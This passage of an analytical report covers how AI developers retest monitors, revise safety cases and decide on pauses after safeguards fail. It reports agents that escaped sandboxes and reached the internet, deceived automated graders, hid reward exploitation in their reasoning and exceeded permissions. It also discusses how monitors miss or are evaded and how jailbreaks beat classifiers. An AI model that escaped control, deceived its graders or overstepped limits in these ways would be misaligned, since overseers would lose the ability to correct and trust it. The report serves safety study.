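Multiplying these results could overstate the combined protection, because the recordings came from agents that did not have the product instructions. An agent that attacks infrastructure despite those instructions may also be better at making its actions look justified, so the automatic review might miss more of them. Finding out requires testing the review on attacks by agents that had the instructions. If the instructions reduce attacks a hundredfold, OpenAI would need about 15,000 runs with them to collect 150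 such attacks, even if every run without them ended in an attack.

### What a replay can prove

OpenAI has also run the records of the July incident through its newer monitors. In August it said the system it had by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, gives more precise figures. As NDTV Profit reports them, the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and over 30 hours before the breach.

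This result is useful because it shows that the July records contained enough evidence to recognize the problem, and that the newer monitors can recognize it early. If they had missed an incident that OpenAI had studied for months, nobody should have trusted them. But passing is much weaker evidence than failing would have been. If the whole incident counts as one trial, the formula for clean trials allows a miss rate of up to 95%. The records cover many agents, but those agents shared messages and methods, so they don't provide many independent trials.

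The developers also knew what they were looking for. After finding the behavior, OpenAI tuned a monitor to detect more of it for its investigation of the incident. It has not said whether the monitors in the replay included those changes. If they did, the replay partly tested them on material used to tune them, and they could perform worse on an unfamiliar incident.

The agents were probably easy to catch, too. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. A model that leaves its intentions out of its reasoning is much harder to catch with a monitor that reads it. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting rewards in training while writing reasoning that hid the behavior. Testing a new monitor on recordings also can't show whether live agents would notice it and change what they write or do.

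The 30-minute figure also depends on which event it is measured from. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents regained internet access on July 8, and the first intrusion into Hugging Face came on July 11. An alert 30 minutes after they got online would have come about two days or more before the breach. "Over 30 hours" fits a later starting point better, such as the night of July 9, when an agent got around the outbound network controls after taking over the machine that ran its sandbox. If that is the escape OpenAI means, the monitors may have taken a day or more to alert after the agents first got online. Publishing the times of both events and of the alert would settle the question.

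The replay's largest omission is that it doesn't test how people would respond to the alert. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff enough time to intervene, and 30 hours does seem ample. But staff also had an alert in June, two weeks before the breach, and let the evaluation continue. They would probably act sooner now, because the newer alerts contain more evidence and come with stricter rules for pausing a run. The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the same staff would receive in an ordinary week, which affects how seriously they would take the real one.

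Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. A week before OpenAI published its October figures, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outside testers had found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring. They tested the monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, not the newer system used in the replay.

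A developer can learn more by rerunning the model in the original situation than by replaying its records. OpenAI did this on a small scale with another model, whose internal use it had paused after the model worked around its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions, and that the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A rerun lets the model react to the safeguards, but OpenAI notes that the model may not misbehave in the same way again. A run in which it behaves well doesn't test the monitor, so the number of unwanted actions it attempted matters, and OpenAI doesn't give that number.

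The severity ratings also need care. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. The rating may be right, since the command could have affected only that machine, but a time-out is not a safeguard. The developer should count what the model attempted as well as what happened when estimating how often the monitor misses.

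Live activity can provide fresh trials, which replays and reruns cannot. In part of OpenAI's current system, probes screen activity first, and the company sends a random 5% of what they pass to a more thorough reviewer. If the reviewer examines 300 harmful cases and finds that the probes had caught all of them, the same 1% limit applies. But a random sample of ordinary activity may contain hardly any harmful cases, and 300 harmless samples give no information about the probes' miss rate. The reviewer must also recognize what the probes missed. If the two share a weakness, attempts that get past both will leave the sample looking clean, so OpenAI would also need to plant simulated attacks in the activity and count how many the reviewer finds.

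## Revising the safety case and deciding whether to keep operating

Once the other layers have been retested, the developer has to decide which of its reasons for calling the system safe still hold, and whether to keep the service running in the meantime. Both decisions are easier if it wrote those reasons down before anyone reported a break.

A *safety case* is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. For example, a claim might be that an output classifier misses at most 1% of requests for weapon instructions, and the evidence might be a log of 300 trials without a miss. The argument is the reasoning that links the log to the claim, for instance that the testers were at least as skilled as the expected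 attackers. Smaller claims support larger ones, up to a single claim about the whole system.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse risk. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Once a model can, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent people from using the ability, and a broken safeguard damages only this second kind of case.

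### Where the broken layer sits in the argument

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or its support. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the support is unsound, though the claim may still be true.

Evidence that a safeguard failed should change confidence differently from evidence that its tests were invalid. Suppose a developer thought there was a 10% chance that its monitor was weak, and clean tests lowered that to 1%. A log of attacks that the monitor missed would rebut the claim that it works and could raise the figure close to 100%. If the developer instead learns that the test attacks never reached the monitor, the tests no longer count as evidence, and the figure goes back to 10%.

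How much of the case needs revising depends on what the developer used the broken layer to prove. In the simplest situation, the argument fails without that layer. Suppose a company claims that its bookkeeping agent can't send customer records to outsiders, and its only argument is that a sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic. A tester then gets the agent to contact an outside server through a software-update service. This rebuts the claim about the sandbox but only undercuts the claim about customer records, because nobody has shown that records can leave by that route. Still, the company has no argument left for the claim about records and should not rely on it. Closing the route restores the old argument only if the company can also explain why there is no other route.

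A layer may instead be one of several supports. Suppose a developer claims that at most 3% of harmful attempts succeed. Layer A misses 10% of attempts, layer B misses 10% of those that pass A, and layer C misses 20% of those that pass both:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.2%

If a break makes A useless, the result rises to 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. The claim still holds, but the limit is now only 1.5 times the estimate, down from 15 times. It also holds only if B and C work as well against attempts that use the break as they did in the earlier tests. If B misses 20% of those attempts instead of 10%, the total is 4% and the claim is false.

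The third situation is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an automated attack tool ran 300 trials against each of two classifiers and a monitor, none succeeded, and the developer concluded that each layer misses at most 1% of attacks. A person then finds a kind of attack that the tool can't produce, and it beats the first classifier half the time. For that kind of attack, the finding rebuts the claim about the first classifier. It also undercuts the claims about the second classifier and the monitor, though nobody has tried the new attack on either. Anthropic saw something similar when a stronger automated attacker succeeded against a model that had looked almost unbreakable with the earlier tool. A quick check is to rerun the old tool against the first classifier. If it still finds nothing, its clean results for the other layers are not evidence that they stop this kind of attack.

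The developer should record each defeater in the safety case, along with the claim it affects, whether it rebuts or undercuts, and what evidence would settle it. In the last example, one break requires three entries. If the developer records only that it patched the first classifier, the safety case will omit the other two doubts even though no one has answered them.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

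*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a full safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. The case's top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a chosen limit. That kind is misuse by people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need the assistant's help for weeks or months.

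The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered, and pays a red team (testers who play the attackers) to get answers. For each tester, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Refusal training and classifiers are tested together, so the results already reflect weaknesses they share. Real bans would keep interrupting the testers, so a separate team measures how much time an attacker loses to a ban, and the developer adds that time whenever a tester on the first team would have been banned.

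The next step turns time into risk. In the model, safeguards affect only how long it takes to get help. If a novice using an unprotected assistant would reach a certain chance of success after *t* days, and evading the safeguards takes *E* days, the novice reaches the same chance after *t* + *E* days. Then

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

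The average accounts for how long different novices are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant didn't exist, and the remainder is the assistant's *uplift*.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a break changes the estimate. Novices start 20 attempts a year, and those who finish the work have a 10% chance of success. Without the assistant, an average of 0.05 attempts a year would succeed.

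| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Safeguards add 60 days | 90 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| A break cuts the 60 days to 5 | 35 | 35% | 0.7 | 0.65 |

The break makes the uplift 13 times larger. A small change in the number of days would have mattered much less, so a developer using this method needs to know both whether the new technique works and how much time it saves.

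An ordinary jailbreak found by the red team doesn't undermine this safety case, because Clymer and colleagues have the testers keep searching for as long as the assistant is in use. The developer updates the curve and responds before the estimated risk passes the limit. A jailbreak found by an outsider can be more serious, because the case includes the claim that the testers are on average more competent than the novices. If an amateur finds in a day what the testers missed in months, that claim is in doubt, and the estimates of evasion time may all be too high.

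The developer in the example also promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because novices still need time to finish their projects. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on example settings. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people try. This is probably too optimistic, since news of a working method could attract people who would not otherwise have started. They acknowledge that the approach doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which they leave for future work.

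### Reasons that don't come from testing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize researchers for borrowing the safety case from older industries without much of its method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases usually concern a finished model. The developer tests it, finds nothing wrong, and concludes it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but they call an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it, but Feakins and colleagues find its discussion of the earlier stages brief.

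This criticism matters a great deal after someone breaks a safeguard, because a developer whose only reason for confidence was that testers had found nothing now has little left. The developer has other reasons, which don't depend on the testers' skill, if it also removed dangerous material from the training data or limited what an agent can reach.

Feakins and colleagues also object to cases that attach evidence directly to a claim without an argument in between. They are criticizing other papers, but the example by Clymer and colleagues has the same weakness in places. It lists "expert assessment" as the only evidence for several claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the risk model is cautious. If a break reveals that the experts overlooked a whole type of request, they present the same problem as the faulty attack tool, because a reader can't tell which of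 their other judgments involved the same oversight.

Another danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", writing a safety case to justify a decision already made. One sign would be a developer rewording its claim after every break until the evidence fits again. Narrowing a claim can be honest, but the developer must then stop any use that depended on the wider claim.

### Choosing a response

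| Response | When it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | The top claim holds even with the broken layer assumed gone | The other layers do worse against attempts that use the break |
| Repair while running | The claim will hold for as long as the repair takes | The repair stops only the reported technique |
| Restrict use | Only some users, tools or subjects depend on the broken layer | Attackers qualify for access while harmless users lose it |
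| Add monitoring | The harm takes longer than detection and response | The monitor shares the weakness, or nobody acts on its alerts |
| Suspend | A necessary premise has failed and the harm could be severe or fast | Harmless use stops, and some users move to less protected systems |

Most developers will combine these. When a necessary premise fails, the developer usually has to choose between restricting use and suspending it, unless the possible harm is minor. When one of several supports fails, the developer can often keep the service running during the repair, provided it has tested the other supports against the new technique.

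The choice is hardest when the break casts doubt on the method used to test the other layers. The developer knows of only one broken layer but has lost its evidence that the rest work. Suspending every system that ever relied on a faulty test would be excessive, but carrying on as before would mean trusting those results anyway. A reasonable compromise is to add monitoring, retest the other layers by a fixed date, and restrict the system if the tests are late.

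### Running for a limited time without a layer

American nuclear plants already have rules like this. Each plant's *technical specifications* list the safety equipment that must work while the reactor runs and how long operators have to restore each item if it fails, called its *allowed outage time*. The NRC's standard specifications typically allow 72 hours when one of two emergency cooling trains is out of service. If operators miss the deadline, they must shut the reactor down unless the NRC grants an exception. If both trains are out and the plant no longer has full emergency cooling capacity, they must start preparing for shutdown within an hour.

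The specifications for emergency diesel generators include a check for shared causes. When one generator fails, operators typically have 24 hours to test the other or show that the cause doesn't affect it. This deadline comes well before the one for repairing the first generator.

Engineers set many of these limits by judgment, but they can also work them out from the added risk:

allowed time = acceptable extra risk ÷ increase in risk per day

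Suppose a chatbot receives 300 requests a day for fraudulent letters, and a break in one safeguard raises the stack's miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. The chatbot then writes 2.7 extra letters a day. A developer willing to accept 20 extra letters has a little over a week to fix the problem.

For a severe harm, the limit can be very short even if attempts are rare. Take again the ten capable groups a year that seek help with a biological weapon, and suppose a break raises the stack's miss rate from 0.1% to 5%. If the developer will accept 0.001 additional expected successes, it can keep operating for about 18 hours with the break unfixed. If news of the break makes attempts ten times as frequent, it can operate for less than two hours. A developer can't simply copy the nuclear calculation, because a published jailbreak can bring in more attackers, whereas a failed pump doesn't make a pipe more likely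 to burst.

An AI developer would also have to define when a layer is out of service. Operators can measure whether a pump delivers the required flow, but a classifier keeps running after a jailbreak and may still stop nearly everything else. One workable definition would count the layer as out of service once somebody has a repeatable technique that gets past it more than, say, 10% of the time.

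The developer would then need to know the miss rate of the remaining layers without the failed one, and to estimate how quickly the technique could spread. It would also have to decide in advance what evidence it needs before counting the failed layer as working again, and blocking the reported technique alone shouldn't be enough.

It is also hard to decide when to start the clock. Nuclear operators start it when they discover the failure, but an attacker may have been using a jailbreak for weeks before the developer hears of it, so part of the acceptable risk may already be used up. The month that Clymer and colleagues allow is the closest published equivalent to an allowed outage time for AI safeguards, but it is a single period for the whole stack, whereas the nuclear limits vary with the equipment that failed.

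### OpenAI's pauses and its 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its work and restarted it in stages. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload and let some resume under stricter isolation. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced these measures on August 18.

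OpenAI took some of these steps before it had proof that it needed them. In August, it said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, and it tightened its controls on that basis. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

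The August announcement also included a rule for stopping individual runs. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff had looked into a genuine alert and let the evaluation continue. If that alert had received the highest priority, the new rule would have called for a pause.

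OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something concerning, but an hour could pass before anyone gives the order to stop. A system called Control Room then carries out the order. Each research job needs Control Room's permission to obtain output from a model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the system can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds, though the research process itself may keep running. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if Control Room fails, all model requests are blocked until it recovers. That arrangement already covers research on the most capable models. It is sensible because an attacker or a fault that disables the stop control also stops the models.

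After a model reached the internet from a training run on September 20, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. On September 28, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

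Under the proposals, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. This makes approval harder, but managers who all read the same document may still miss the same flaw. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model's output, for example to generate training data or to grade other models. That would help them find other layers that could fail for the same reason as the broken one.

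The proposals partly answer the complaint that AI safety cases begin at release. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes them but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would be an improvement, because a developer that records only successful violations can't tell how often only its last safeguard prevented one.

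In November, OpenAI said it relies on different layers at different stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, OpenAI can't yet count on the model's alignment, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees or customers are using the model, the model needs wider access, and its trained behavior and the controls around it matter more.

The same break can therefore be serious at one stage and minor at another. A gap in network isolation undermines a training run that is supposed to have no internet access, but matters much less for a product that browses the web anyway. Deception, by contrast, matters more after release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. Both faults are easier to contain in a closed research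 environment than in millions of conversations. Withholding an unreleased model is also far less disruptive than acting after launch, because no existing users lose access.

### What false alarms cost

A rule that stops activity whenever there is doubt will often stop harmless activity. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 research runs a month, and one of them involves a real escape. The monitor detects it but also flags 0.1% of the harmless runs, or about ten false alarms. If each stop wastes $100,000 in idle computers and lost work, the false alarms cost $1 million a month. That is worth paying if the escape would have caused more than $1 million in damage.

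Letting staff clear alerts saves money, but they can make mistakes. If they correctly clear eight of the ten false alarms, they save $800,000. If they also have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the real one, clearing alerts is worthwhile only if an escape would do less than $4 million in damage. For anything worse, the developer would do better to stop the run on every alert and investigate afterward. A requirement for conclusive proof, like OpenAI's, should lower the chance of wrongly clearing a real alert, but it also leaves more false alarms uncleared after 30 minutes.

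OpenAI has not published the figures needed to make this calculation for its own system. CIOL notes that the company hasn't said how often Control Room has ended a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. In one of its products, a false alarm is less disruptive because the monitor only pauses the session, and the user can resume if the alert was false. However, the user making that decision may be in a hurry to finish the task.

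Suspensions also weaken a developer's position in the market. In a December report, OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed common standards so that more careful companies would not lose out. OpenAI has an interest in its competitors facing the same limits, but the problem is real. If a company loses customers every time it pauses as a precaution, its managers will be tempted to demand stronger evidence before the next pause.

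Cautious estimates can have a similar effect. Clymer and colleagues warn that an evaluation with too many pessimistic assumptions risks "crying wolf". Staff who have seen ten unnecessary stops may take the eleventh alert less seriously, so the developer should count false alarms as a safety risk as well as a financial cost.

### Suspension or continued service for Fable 5

The best case for suspending Fable 5 relies on what officials could have known on June 12. A simple technique had produced exploit code that the classifiers were supposed to block, and nobody had publicly shown whether the technique worked on harder targets. Cyberattacks can also happen within hours, so a month of repairs would be too slow. The government could reverse a mistaken suspension, unlike a theft of data.

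The best case for keeping Fable 5 in service depends on what attackers gained from the break, which is a different argument from the one the classifiers were meant to support. If weaker models could already produce everything the technique had released, as Anthropic maintained, it gave attackers almost no uplift, however many times they used it. Suspending Fable 5 would then have done little to stop them, and would have cut off all its harmless users, including some who were finding and repairing flaws in their own software.

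The disagreement was mostly about whether the technique also worked on difficult targets, which a few days of testing could probably have shown. In the meantime, restricting the model would have been better than either full service or a long suspension. Limiting access to known customers would have been safer than blocking only cybersecurity requests, which would have relied on the same kind of classifier that had just failed. Suspending the model for a few days while Anthropic arranged this seems easy to defend, but nearly three weeks without access for any purpose seems hard to justify on the published evidence. Officials may have had more evidence. Anthropic had also left itself no middle option, because it couldn't check users' nationality.
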